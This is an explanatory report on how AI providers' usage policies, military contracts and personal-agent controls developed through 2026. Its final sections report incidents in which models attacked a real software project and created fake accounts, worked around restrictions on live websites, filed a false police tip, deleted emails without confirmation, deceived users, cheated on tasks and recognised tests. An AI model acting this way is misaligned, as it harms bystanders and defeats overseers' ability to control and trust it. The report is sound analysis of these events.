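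The same campaign may use ChatGPT to draft a speech for a candidate to deliver, brainstorm slogans, or summarise polls for its staff. OpenAI says it restricts campaigning to give the public, civil society and governments more time to adapt to AI. A reviewer could correct a false statement in one of the emails, but the campaign could still send far more tailored messages than its staff could write. In 2021 OpenAI may have refused to approve tweet generators for similar reasons.

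Anthropic, by contrast, loosened its rules on political content. In June 2024 it prohibited promoting any candidate, party, issue or position. In 2025 it replaced this with narrower bans on deception, disruption and voter targeting, after users said the old rule had hindered policy research, civic education and political writing. Rijo reports that the 2026 policy drops the general ban on targeting voters based on individual profiles. So the campaign could probably use Claude to write its three versions without a reviewer, provided the emails were truthful and did not hide that AI wrote them.

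Anthropic is stricter about criminal justice. Its 2024 policy prohibited using Claude to "make determinations", such as decisions on parole or sentencing. The current policy prohibits using Claude to "make or suggest" such decisions, and also covers decisions about whom to investigate, arrest or prosecute. A judge who asked Claude to suggest a sentence would break the rule even if she reviewed and rejected the suggestion. An arbitrator in a commercial dispute could use a suggested outcome after meaningful review. OpenAI allows some law enforcement uses if it approves them first.

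### Prior approval returns for some customers

Most developers still do not need a provider's permission to launch an application. Providers again require approval for smaller groups of customers, and approval now depends more on who the customer is and what access they want.

Anthropic's automated safeguards block some requests in fields where the same knowledge can help both attackers and defenders. A security firm that tests its clients' computers with their permission may have requests blocked, but this does not necessarily mean that the firm has broken the policy. The firm can apply to Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program for adjusted safeguards, and a similar programme exists for the life sciences. Verification checks whether the customer is eligible for the adjusted safeguards, but it does not require a person to approve each of Claude's later actions.

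OpenAI can exempt partners from some of its bans after considering the partner, the proposed use, the safeguards and the partner's commitments to comply. Since November 2026 it has also required approval for "model-access intermediaries", services that give other people direct access to its models. An example would be a service that lets customers use several companies' models directly through one account. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Adds Review and Approval Before Direct Model Access* (2026), an app does not need this approval merely because it uses a model for its own features, so a recipe app could use an OpenAI model to suggest dinners without it.

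According to *OpenAI更新使用政策，模型路由器、AI网关提供访问权限前需经审批* (2026), a report on the Chinese financial site East Money (东方财富网), once approved, intermediaries must continue to match OpenAI's safeguards, investigate violations and coordinate enforcement with the company. These duties make sense because OpenAI replaced its pre-launch review with monitoring, and an intermediary can make it harder to see who is sending which requests. The same revision tightened the wording on using OpenAI's outputs to train competing models, a practice that is also easier to hide behind an intermediary.

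OpenAI was similarly wary of open-ended applications in 2021. It now lets developers build them freely, but it wants to check whether a company that gives its users direct access will control those users.

### Customer feedback and European law

Anthropic has acknowledged that customers influence its rules. In 2025 it cited user feedback as a reason for changing its rules on political content. Its *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) attributes the policy's yearly revisions to customer feedback and its models' changing abilities, and notes that Claude had taken on "longer, more independent work". The update also mentions misuse in influence operations, weapons development and surveillance.

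Customer feedback probably explains why Anthropic's 2026 policy has so many exclusions, since a company with a product needs to know whether the policy covers a particular summary or payment. But Anthropic does not identify which exclusions customers requested. OpenAI gave even less explanation for its move from decisions to actions. Its *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026) says only that the company clarified its requirements for high-stakes uses.

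European law is another likely influence. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if those decisions have legal or similarly significant effects. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be such a decision if a lender relies heavily on the score. Anthropic's 2026 list likewise includes both producing the score and refusing the loan.

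European data protection authorities have advised since 2018 that human involvement in a decision must be more than a token gesture, and that the person must have the authority and competence to change the decision. Anthropic's current definition of review is very close to this.

Article 22 is more permissive than Anthropic's policy in one respect. It allows fully automated decisions if a contract makes them necessary, if the person explicitly consents, or if another law authorises them with suitable safeguards. In the first two cases, the person can demand human intervention and contest the decision. The insurer might therefore be allowed to deny the kitchen claim automatically and offer a human review afterwards. Anthropic's policy requires the review beforehand, even if the owner consents, and also applies outside Europe.

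The EU's AI Act imposes a broader duty of human oversight on systems it classifies as high-risk, including many used in hiring, education, credit and migration. Makers must design these systems so that people can understand their limits, avoid relying on them too much, override their outputs and stop them. Organisations that use them must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. In insurance, the high-risk category covers only risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance, so the kitchen claim would fall outside it but still come under both providers' policies.

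This duty cannot have forced the companies to write their 2024 and 2025 rules. The Act scheduled it to begin in August 2026 for most of these uses, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying it until as late as December 2027. The companies may still have been preparing for it. OpenAI's areas include "migration" and "product safety components", which closely follow the Act's categories, and its rule against inferring emotions at work and in education has the same medical and safety exceptions as the Act. OpenAI revised its policy "to clarify prohibitions under applicable laws" on 29 January 2025, four days before the Act's first bans took effect.

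### Whether the review can become a formality

A common criticism of these rules is that "human review" is undefined, so a company can comply by having an employee click "approve". This is largely true of OpenAI's clause, which does not require the reviewer to understand the subject, see the evidence or have the power to refuse. Under that clause, approving a hundred denials at once could count as review, although OpenAI might disagree.

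Anthropic's 2026 wording addresses part of the criticism. An employee who knows nothing about insurance, or who cannot overturn a denial, does not count as a qualified reviewer. Approving a hundred denials without reading them would be hard to call meaningful review. The review must also take place before the insurer acts.

But Anthropic does not define "meaningfully". Suppose the insurer's system recommends denying or reducing 480 claims a day, and two qualified claims handlers review them. If each works eight hours without a break, they have two minutes per claim. In that time, a handler might notice that a policy had expired but could hardly compare photographs, estimates and exclusions. Anthropic's usage policy sets no minimum review time or maximum caseload, and it does not require the insurer to record how often the handlers overrule the system.

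Evidence from coding agents suggests that such limits matter. Anthropic's paid testers refused dangerous commands less often as a session went on, even though they had the authority to refuse them. Qualified claims handlers may do better because they have more expertise and more at stake. But authority and training do not prevent fatigue, and a reviewer who agrees with the system 95 times in a row may read the next case less carefully.

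Anthropic holds the qualified person who reviews the result responsible for it. This could help, since people are more careful when they could lose their job or licence over a mistake. It can also be unfair, because an insurer decides how many claims its handlers must review. If it gives them two minutes per claim, it could blame them for errors that nobody could have caught in that time.

Enforcement is also difficult, because Anthropic usually cannot see whether a review took place. Rijo notes that the company may now restrict a customer when it suspects a violation, whereas the 2025 policy referred to violations it had learned of. The disclosure requirement may give Anthropic better grounds for suspicion. A homeowner who knows that AI helped deny a claim can ask who reviewed it and what that person looked at, and can complain if the insurer has no answer.

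## 2024 to 2026: military use and autonomous weapons

OpenAI and Anthropic published rules that require insurers and employers to have a person review certain decisions. The two AI companies' limits on military customers depend more on individual contracts, which outsiders rarely see in full.

### Three companies change their wording

OpenAI's 2023 usage policy listed "military and warfare" next to "weapons development" among activities with a high risk of physical harm. Read literally, it barred an army from using GPT-4 even to summarise a maintenance manual. In January 2024 OpenAI deleted the military entry, which allowed uses like this. It still told customers not to "develop or use weapons", so an army could not use its models to design a missile.

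By October 2025, OpenAI's policy prohibited "weapons development, procurement, or use, including conventional weapons" and required the company's approval for any national security or intelligence purpose. In under two years, the rule for military customers had changed from a general ban to no special rule, and then to prior approval. The version in force since 20 November 2026 extends the approval requirement to law enforcement.

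Google's 2018 AI principles listed applications the company would not pursue, including weapons and other technologies meant mainly "to cause or directly facilitate injury to people". Google removed the list in February 2025. In the new principles, it promises "appropriate human oversight" and conformity with widely accepted principles of international law and human rights. The old list covered Google's own conduct and was never part of its customers' contracts, so removing it gave customers no new permissions, but it left Google free to take on work it had previously ruled out.

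Anthropic kept its ban on weapons but made exceptions to other rules. In June 2024 it announced that selected government agencies could use its model, Claude, for lawful foreign intelligence analysis. Anthropic now says it may tailor its restrictions to a government customer's "public mission and legal authorities", so its public policy does not reliably show what the US military could do with Claude.

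### What "fully autonomous" means

A US Defense Department directive defines levels of autonomy in weapons. (The department has also called itself the Department of War since September 2025.) According to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), a weapon is autonomous if, once activated, it can "select and engage targets" without further human intervention. This is also called "full autonomy" or "human out of the loop." An operator can halt an attack by a human-supervised (on the loop) weapon, while a semi-autonomous (in the loop) weapon attacks only targets that an operator has selected.

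The directive allows all three kinds. It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but they can do so before the weapon is launched. The weapon may operate by itself only after someone has decided how, when, where and why to use it, and determined that this use complies with the law of war and the rules of engagement.

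Suppose a commander wants to stop mobile rocket launchers from crossing a valley at night, and the software on her armed drone identifies a truck as a launcher. If the drone is semi-autonomous, an operator studies the video and decides whether to fire. If it is human-supervised, the drone begins the attack and the operator has a few seconds to stop it. If it is fully autonomous, it fires without an operator's input.

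Even the fully autonomous strike could meet the US standard. The commander may have limited the drone to attacking launchers in that valley for two hours, excluded the area around a village, and checked that the software had passed tests in similar terrain. She would then have exercised judgment over the use of force, even though nobody had looked at the truck. An operator watching the video might notice if the truck was carrying drainpipes, but might miss it after just approving forty correct identifications.

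The Department could therefore promise human judgment and still use the kind of weapon Anthropic refused to support. The dispute was about what the Department might do later. In April 2026, the Congressional Research Service found no public evidence that the Department was using Claude or any other leading AI model in autonomous weapons.

### What each side asked for

In July 2025 the US Department of Defense awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. According to SiliconANGLE's *Court rules Pentagon can’t ban Anthropic’s AI models* (2026), a dispute with Anthropic began that autumn, when the Department wanted Claude on its internal platform, GenAI.mil. The Department asked Anthropic to replace its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons with permission for "all lawful uses".

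In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered similar language for all the Department's AI contracts. That month US forces captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, reportedly with help from Claude. The Congressional Research Service cites reports that Anthropic asked how the Department was using its model, and that officials began to fear the company would try to restrict that use.

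Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and gave him three days to accept the new terms. Amodei refused on 26 February in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026). He wrote that Anthropic would continue to support intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations, but not mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons.

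He argued that current models were "simply not reliable enough" for fully autonomous weapons, but that such weapons might one day prove critical to national defence. He said Anthropic had offered to work with the Department on making them more reliable, and that the Department had not accepted.

Amodei objected to surveillance even if the technology worked. The US government can buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant. Each record may reveal little, but AI can combine them into detailed pictures of people's lives across the whole population. A contract that allowed every lawful use would allow this, and Amodei thought the law had not caught up with AI.

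The Department had threatened to declare Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a label that can exclude a company from defence work, and to use the Defense Production Act to force it to remove the limits. Amodei pointed out that the first threat treated Claude as a danger to national security and the second as essential to it.

On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced the designation. That night OpenAI said it had agreed to supply models for the Department's classified network. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Reaches Agreement With Pentagon to Deploy AI Models* (2026) quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying that the agreement included human responsibility for the use of force and a ban on domestic mass surveillance.

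The two deals sounded more alike than they probably were. The wording published in OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* bars the company's models from independently directing autonomous weapons "in any case where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". The Department's directive requires human judgment but not manual control of each attack. Read literally, the clause could therefore let the drone in the valley choose the truck itself if the system had passed the required tests. The Department can also revise its directive. It must notify Congress within 30 days of any change, but that rule does not require Congress's approval.

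### Two designations and two courts

The Department excluded Anthropic under two laws, so the company had to sue in two courts, as Anthropic (2026) explained in its appeal brief. The courts reached opposite results.

| | Designation under defence procurement law | Designation under the 2018 supply chain security law |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal district court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. |
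| First ruling | Blocked on 26 March | Left in force on 8 April |
| Main ruling | Unlawful, 27 August | Lawful, 25 September |
| Next step | The government was expected to appeal | Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October |

Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its criticism and denied it due process. In the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), she noted that the government had banned defence contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, "even if unrelated to the military", and called the record offered in justification "slim". According to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026), Lin also noted that the Pentagon had kept seeking work with Anthropic after the designation, which did not suggest a genuine fear of sabotage.

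Lin's ruling left the Department free to choose another supplier by lawful means, MeriTalk reported. The designation under the 2018 law also remained in force, and the Department was already replacing Claude. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, reported on 11 September that the replacement was nearly complete for classified work.

The D.C. Circuit then ruled for the Department by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The 2018 law defines a supply chain risk as the risk that someone may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product to disrupt its use, among other things. Judge Gregory Katsas pointed out that Anthropic trains Claude to refuse certain tasks, and that such restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. A disagreement over whether the contract allowed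 Claude's use in a current overseas operation had left the Department unsure that the model would work when needed.

Amodei had said that Anthropic never objected to particular military operations. Both accounts could be true if Anthropic asked about an operation without opposing it, but officials may have heard the question as a warning.

The majority also rejected the retaliation claim, reasoning that the Department had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for supporting AI regulation. Lin's ruling concerned the other designation, but the two courts read the government's motives differently.

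The appeals court counted safeguards trained into a model as evidence that a supplier might disable its product. This is awkward for OpenAI and Anthropic, which have replaced much of their earlier human review with safeguards of that kind, such as refusals of bank transfers. The court's concern has some basis, since a provider can change how a model behaves and a refusal during an operation could lead to deaths. But Anthropic had stated its limits openly, and a customer can plan around a published limit more easily than around secret sabotage.

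Anthropic asked all the court's active judges to rehear the case. On 20 November, Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that they probably would, because the full court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. At the start of December 2026, the Department could still exclude Claude from its systems and from contractors' work for it.

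### OpenAI's approval and Anthropic's ban

OpenAI published its national security principles on 8 July 2026. OpenAI's *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026) says they apply to the existing Defense Department contract as well as future ones. The document summarises that contract as allowing "no use of OpenAI technology to direct autonomous weapons systems", a broader ban than the one in the published clause.

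In the principles, OpenAI refuses to support mass domestic surveillance, high-stakes decisions without appropriate human judgment, and uses that evade the law or oversight. It does not rule out offensive military operations. Work on targeting is "not categorically disallowed" but requires closer scrutiny, which should cover how directly the system contributes to the use of force and whether people can manage it effectively.

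OpenAI's position on autonomous weapons resembles the Department's. Appropriate judgment "does not require a human decision on every discrete system action", but people must make informed decisions about the type of target, the area, the duration and other limits. OpenAI also recognises that reviewers may defer to a system or lack the time to assess its output. It promises to consider whether reviewers can exercise real judgment, not just whether someone is nominally in the loop.

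The usage policy in force since 20 November makes these principles part of the rules for customers. A government agency that wants to use OpenAI's models for national security must get approval and preserve human judgment over the use of force. The ordinary ban on weapons still applies unless OpenAI grants an exception.

Anthropic's public ban is more detailed. Customers may not put weapons on drones or write software for operating weapons, "including targeting, fire control, or engagement". The policy also prohibits tracking people without their consent for "battlefield management". Claude may fly a civilian drone if a qualified person can stop it and the other safety conditions are met, but it may not fly an armed drone under any level of supervision.

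The table applies these rules to the drone in the valley. Anthropic's offer to the Department was much more permissive than its public policy.

| Who decides on the strike | Anthropic's public policy | Anthropic's position in February 2026 | OpenAI's principles |
|---|---|---|---|
| An operator approves it | Prohibited | Apparently acceptable | Possible after closer scrutiny |
| The drone attacks, and an operator can stop it | Prohibited | Unclear | Possible after closer scrutiny |
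| The drone attacks without further human involvement | Prohibited | Refused | Possible if people authorised the mission and set adequate limits |

Amodei defended "partially autonomous" weapons and rejected those that take people out of the loop "entirely". A supervised weapon whose operator has five seconds to stop an attack falls somewhere between the two, so it is unclear whether he would accept it.

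OpenAI's rules may also be oddly stricter for some civilian uses than for military ones. An insurer must have a person review the denial of a €4,000 claim, but under the national security principles, an approved military customer might not need anyone to review an individual strike. OpenAI could reply that insurers have time for individual review and commanders sometimes don't. That may justify different procedures, but a mistaken strike is far harder to put right than a wrongly denied claim.

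### Who should set the limits

The government's best argument begins with accountability. Voters can remove a president, Congress can cut off funds, and courts can enforce the law, but citizens cannot vote out the head of an AI company. If every supplier added its own moral limits, the armed forces would have to plan around different private rules that could change with each contract. Acting Attorney General Todd Blanche, quoted in Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*, said that military authority belonged to the president and the Department, "not a tech company".

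OpenAI agrees that accountable democratic institutions should decide how governments use AI, and adds that democracies need access to powerful models to defend themselves against states that accept no such limits. But "any lawful use" leaves much of the decision to the executive, because there is little law on the subject. As of April 2026, Congress had not legislated on how the Department uses AI models or how reliable they must be. OpenAI therefore also supports legislation on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons.

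The supplier's best argument is that, after months of testing a model, it may know better than the buyer how the model fails, and should not have to sell it for a purpose in which those failures would kill people. Refusing such a sale does not give the company control of military operations. Anthropic did not ask to approve individual operations. In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) wrote that operational decisions belonged to the military and that the company's exceptions concerned only "high-level usage areas".

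Amodei published no test results to support his judgment about weapons, but evidence from civilian products makes caution reasonable. Even GPT-6 Astra sometimes made unauthorised transactions in OpenAI's office tests. Even occasional actions of this kind would be alarming in a weapon, although those tests do not measure how well a model recognises a rocket launcher.

The reliability argument should weaken if models improve and suitable tests confirm the improvement. The surveillance argument should grow stronger as models improve, because a more capable model makes mass surveillance easier. It is also a political judgment on which Anthropic has no special expertise, although a company does not need such expertise to decline work it considers wrong.

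A supplier's right to refuse is compatible with a government's right to buy elsewhere. At the appeals hearing in May, Anthropic's lawyer argued that the Department could simply not buy a model that did not meet its needs, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). The Department's answer, that contractors might build Claude into the systems they supplied, was fair. That risk can justify keeping Claude out of military work, but not Hegseth's original ban on contractors doing unrelated business with Anthropic. Employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in a personal capacity, filed a brief supporting Anthropic, although their companies were competing for the same customer.

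### How this differs from commercial products

Commercial agents gained autonomy mostly without changes to usage policies, but military customers needed explicit permission. OpenAI gave it by deleting its ban on military use, and Anthropic by writing exceptions into contracts. By October 2025, OpenAI required prior approval for national security work, about three years after it dropped that requirement for most developers.

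The Defense Department also applied a different kind of pressure from programmers, who stopped reading approval prompts when they tired of them. It threatened to exclude a supplier from its market, and then did so.

Human approval also protects different people in military use than in shopping. A shopper who confirms an order is mostly guarding against their own loss, but the driver of the truck in the valley is not a customer, cannot appeal to the provider, and may never know that an AI system was involved.

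Providers may also find it harder to check compliance. OpenAI relies on monitoring to enforce its commercial rules, but it accepts that its view of highly sensitive government work "may appropriately be limited". It proposes that officials with the necessary access oversee such uses, supported where needed by audit logs and automated misuse detection. If a drone fires at the wrong target, the provider may therefore learn of it only if the government tells it.

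## 2026: personal agents with access to accounts, and incidents on live systems

Operator, OpenAI's first browser agent, started work only when its user gave it a task. The personal agents of 2026 keep running between conversations, act through their users' accounts, and look for useful things to do. Their users may no longer choose each task, let alone approve each step.

### OpenClaw, Muse and Dots

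OpenClaw, an open-source program by the Austrian developer Peter Steinberger, made personal agents popular in early 2026. It runs on its owner's computer, takes instructions through messaging apps such as WhatsApp, and uses a model from whichever provider the owner pays. A timer prompts it, every half hour by default, to check whether anything needs doing. The owner decides which accounts it can reach and which commands need approval.

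Meta's Muse and OpenAI's Dots are for people who would rather not set up software themselves. Muse is free, and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said on 21 October that more than 10 million people in the US and Canada had set up accounts in a month and a half (CNA, *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy*, 2026).

OpenAI launched its Dots agents on 29 September 2026 for subscribers to its $100-a-month Pro plan and opened them to the $20 Plus plan on 2 December. *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI said it had used the intervening months to make the agents more reliable with Pro users' help. Its models had also become cheaper to run. A month earlier, the head of ChatGPT's consumer business had said a wider release would require a breakthrough in computing efficiency, so cost was at least part of the reason for the delay.

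OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot* says that from 18 November the company made dots available by default to eligible business, university and healthcare organisations on its larger plans, unless an administrator opted out. Some employees therefore got the agent without anyone at their organisation deciding to adopt it.

Each dot has its own computer and a browser that runs on OpenAI's servers, so it can work while the user's laptop is closed. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* gives the example of a television that drops in price by $300 a few weeks after the user buys it. Without being asked to look for a refund, the dot notices the sale, checks whether the shop refunds the difference, and starts a refund request once the user approves. The user approves only the last step, which involves the shop, and by then the dot has presumably searched their email or purchase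 history.

The journalist Casey Newton's dot turned down a radio invitation because it clashed with his schedule, answered a bookkeeper's questions, and found a lease and city documents to help complete an insurance form. He was impressed, according to *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* (2026), Newsroom America's summary of his report. Even in these small jobs, a mistake would reach someone outside the conversation, such as an insurer who receives the wrong figure.

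### What a dot has to ask about

Users tell a dot what it may do on its own, partly through settings called Custom Rules. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) also lists a separate check before a dot acts. Some actions have fixed conditions. The table is based on OpenAI's help pages, including *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*, and on Xcelcor's *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you* (2026), a security guide that quotes them.

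| Action | What the user must do |
|---|---|
| Open a new website | Approve it, unless the user has chosen a looser setting |
| Sign in with a saved password | Approve the login once, after which the dot stays signed in until the session expires |
| Make a payment or booking | Confirm it |
| Transfer money or change a password | Take over and do it personally |

The two looser settings for websites are "Auto approve", which lets ChatGPT check the address and ask the user only if it seems unsafe, and "Always allow", which OpenAI advises against. With automatic approval, a model takes over a decision from the user, much as in coding agents. But a website's address reveals little about what strangers may have posted there, and a reputable shop's site can include a product review that contains a prompt injection.

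After approving a website, users must still confirm each booking and payment the dot makes there, as Notebookcheck points out. Login approval is a weaker control, because a user who approves a login to check one order also gives the dot access to the account for later tasks, until the session expires or the user clears the site's cookies. Operator also kept its users signed in, but it worked only on tasks they had given it.

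Dots have limits on the most serious actions, such as bank transfers. Operator refused these altogether, while a dot hands them to the user. This protects the money equally well if the user checks the recipient and amount.

Users can review a dot's actions in an Activity view and pause the dot at any time. However, Xcelcor quotes OpenAI as saying that users cannot currently view or directly change individual dot memories. If a dot wrongly records that its user always accepts evening appointments, the user may discover the error only when the dot arranges one.

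### Spending and losses

On 13 November OpenAI introduced ChatGPT Wallet, which lets dots make purchases, at first only for Pro subscribers in the US. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026), the agent never receives the user's card details, and every purchase requires a security check. Steele (2026), in *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases*, reports that the user reviews the items and the total, chooses a card, and approves the purchase with something like a fingerprint or face scan.

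Requiring the user's fingerprint is a stronger safeguard than Operator's confirmation prompt, which depended on the model to ask. A model that fails to ask, or follows a prompt injection, cannot supply the fingerprint. However, a scan, like a click, doesn't show that the user read the order.

Users must approve each purchase from the wallet, and a dot has no budget to spend on its own. OpenAI expects users to delegate more of the process over time. A monthly limit or a list of permitted shops would then matter much more, because the user might not see a mistaken purchase until after the dot had paid.

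OpenAI says existing card protections still apply to "eligible disputes". US law limits a cardholder's liability for unauthorised use of a credit card to $50, but the use is unauthorised only if whoever used the card had no actual, implied or apparent authority. A user who approved an order would have trouble meeting that test, and would probably have to rely on the shop's returns policy if the agent had picked the wrong television. It is less clear who would pay if an agent with standing permission to shop bought something its user never wanted. OpenAI's consumer terms make the user responsible for the output.

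OpenClaw's users have even less recourse against its makers. Its open-source licence offers no warranty and disclaims liability. Users also run the agent themselves, so those who lose money have no company operating it to complain to.

Zuckerberg has said that Meta plans to fund Muse by taking a share of transactions, according to the same Newsroom America summary. This would give Meta a reason to make purchases easy, including by having the agent ask fewer questions, but also a reason to avoid bad purchases, since refunds and angry customers are expensive. Which incentive is stronger may depend on whether Meta keeps its share when a customer returns the goods.

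In February 2026, Summer Yue, who worked on AI alignment at Meta, wrote on X that her OpenClaw agent had begun deleting her emails although she had told it to confirm before acting. She could not stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer it was using. She believed the agent had lost her instruction when it condensed a long history to fit within the model's limits. The instruction existed only as text for the model to follow. If the software had blocked deletions until she approved them, the agent could not have deleted her emails without her approval, even after losing the instruction.

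### Who may connect an agent to a subscription

Many people wanted to run OpenClaw on the Claude subscription they already paid for. In February 2026, Anthropic clarified in its Claude Code documentation that they could not. Login credentials from Free, Pro and Max plans were for Anthropic's own products, and using them in any other tool broke the consumer terms. Developers of other tools were supposed to use the API, which charges for each request.

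In April, Anthropic told subscribers that their plans would no longer cover tools such as OpenClaw and that they would have to pay separately for that use. It explained that it had not designed subscriptions for this kind of use. Anthropic can offer subscriptions at a fixed price because most people use much less than the maximum, but an agent that wakes every half hour, day and night, uses far more than a person typing questions.

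Anthropic may also have had a safety reason for the February rule. Claude Code has permission modes and a classifier that Anthropic maintains, whereas an outside program may have neither. Anthropic can also investigate strange behaviour more easily in software it wrote. But the rule was poorly suited to preventing dangerous actions, since a user could still run the same agent with the same access to their email by paying for the API. It limited who could get the cheaper price, not what the agent could do on its own. Critics who saw the rule as a way to favour Anthropic's own products had a fair point about its effect, although a company is entitled to charge heavy users more.

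### Who may bring an agent to a website

A website may refuse an agent even if the provider and the user both allow it. In November 2025 Amazon sued Perplexity, whose Comet browser includes an agent that can shop in a user's Amazon account. Amazon complained that Comet entered customers' accounts without Amazon's permission and disguised the agent as an ordinary Chrome browser. Perplexity replied that an agent working for a user should have the same rights as the user, and accused Amazon of protecting its advertising business.

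In March 2026, federal judge Maxine Chesney granted Amazon a preliminary injunction against Perplexity. She found that Amazon would probably show that Perplexity's Comet had its users' permission but not Amazon's. The appeals court temporarily suspended her order later that month. A preliminary injunction applies only while a case continues, so neither ruling settled whether Perplexity had broken the law.

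Chesney's distinction matters well beyond Amazon, because confirmation prompts establish only that the user agrees. A dot's user may approve the website, the login and the purchase even though the website's owner has barred the agent. If higher courts accept her reasoning, a provider will need permission from both the user and the website's owner for many ordinary errands.

Amazon's safety argument is reasonable. A hijacked agent can misuse an account, and a shop has more trouble detecting fraud if it cannot tell software from customers. But Amazon also sells advertising that an agent may ignore, and it has its own shopping assistants. The safety concern would justify requiring agents to identify themselves and meet security standards, though it is a weaker reason to exclude a well-behaved outside agent while the shop's own assistant does the same job.

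OpenAI faces similar resistance, though without a lawsuit. Pogorelec (2026) notes in *ChatGPT Wallet lets agents pay without seeing your card number* that shops' fraud filters may block purchases made through OpenAI's wallet. The filters may block a legitimate agent simply because it behaves unlike a human shopper, even if the shop has no objection to AI. OpenAI published tools and guidance to help businesses recognise such purchases. These can solve the technical problem, but they won't persuade a retailer to accept agents if it wants customers to see its advertisements.

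### Incidents on real systems

The best-documented serious incidents of 2026 happened during testing and internal use, not in customers' products, but they still affected people who had not agreed to take part.

In July the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, was evaluating the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 when the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute reported in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) that no harm had resulted. The test ran with internet access on and Anthropic's cyber safeguards off, a setup ordinary customers would not have had.

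The institute later replayed the scenario and told the model that the target was a real person with no connection to the test, but the model did not attack less often. When the institute asked it separately about attacking, it often answered that this would be harmful, so it could apparently recognise the harm without changing what it did during a task. Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty" in *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (October 2026).

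That finding is a reason not to rely on a model's stated values, but it gives some support for having a second model review an agent's actions. A reviewer judges the proposed action in isolation, which is closer to the question the institute asked separately. Mythos 5 often answered that question correctly, but not always, so such a reviewer would probably have missed some of the attacks.

On 9 October Anthropic disclosed that, during its evaluations and internal use, Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. According to Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), Claude had in most cases met a restriction and worked around it instead of stopping. The company described the impact as minimal.

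One of these cases involved a much weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, which in July submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam, so it apparently did not mislead an investigation, but the incident took two months to be detected and reported. Fortune and The Business Times reported in October that the police called the delay "unacceptable".

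OpenAI also disclosed several cases where its agents had misbehaved in tests. The day before it launched Dots, it announced that it had scrapped a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because it regularly deceived users about what it had done. OpenAI said GPT-6 Astra, the model it used for Dots at launch, was much better aligned.

### How often agents cheat

In early December the security company Gray Swan began publishing its test results in a *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. For one part of the tracker, Gray Swan runs each model as an agent through 25 scenarios and reports the share of runs in which the model cheats on its task.

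| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Google's Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| xAI's Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Even at the lowest rate, an agent would have a 55 percent chance of cheating at least once in 100 independent runs. These figures apply to tasks like Gray Swan's, and because the tests covered only 25 scenarios, they may be a poor guide to how often an agent would cheat when booking a dentist's appointment.

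The comparison between models is more useful. Google made both the third and the last model in the table, so to judge how an agent will behave, a customer needs to know the model as well as the company. The model can be hard to identify. Forlini reports that OpenAI now sends different Dots tasks to different models, some of which need less computing power than its best. GPT-6.2 Astra's low score does not show how a model with lower computing needs would behave when a dot uses it for a routine errand.

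### Anthropic's suspension and the European Commission

After its October review, Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. This protects outsiders immediately, because an agent without internet access cannot send anything to the police.

Testing on mock websites also makes the evaluations less realistic. Real websites change, break and contain text written by strangers, so an agent that behaves well on a copy may behave differently on the original. The UK institute found that newer Claude models attacked less often in its scenario, but also said more often that they were being tested, so some of the improvement may have come from being better at recognising tests. If agents can recognise mock websites as tests, good results on them are weaker evidence of how the agents will behave in customers' accounts.

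Regulators may also intervene. On 4 December, according to Reuters, Bloomberg reported that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month. Both companies had disclosed that agents had escaped test environments and hacked other systems. By mid-October, the Commission had reportedly asked the companies how they contained and tested their models.

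Since August 2026 the EU's AI Act has allowed the Commission to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale, and fine their providers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Next Web reported in October that some lawyers argue the Act's research exemption covers these tests.

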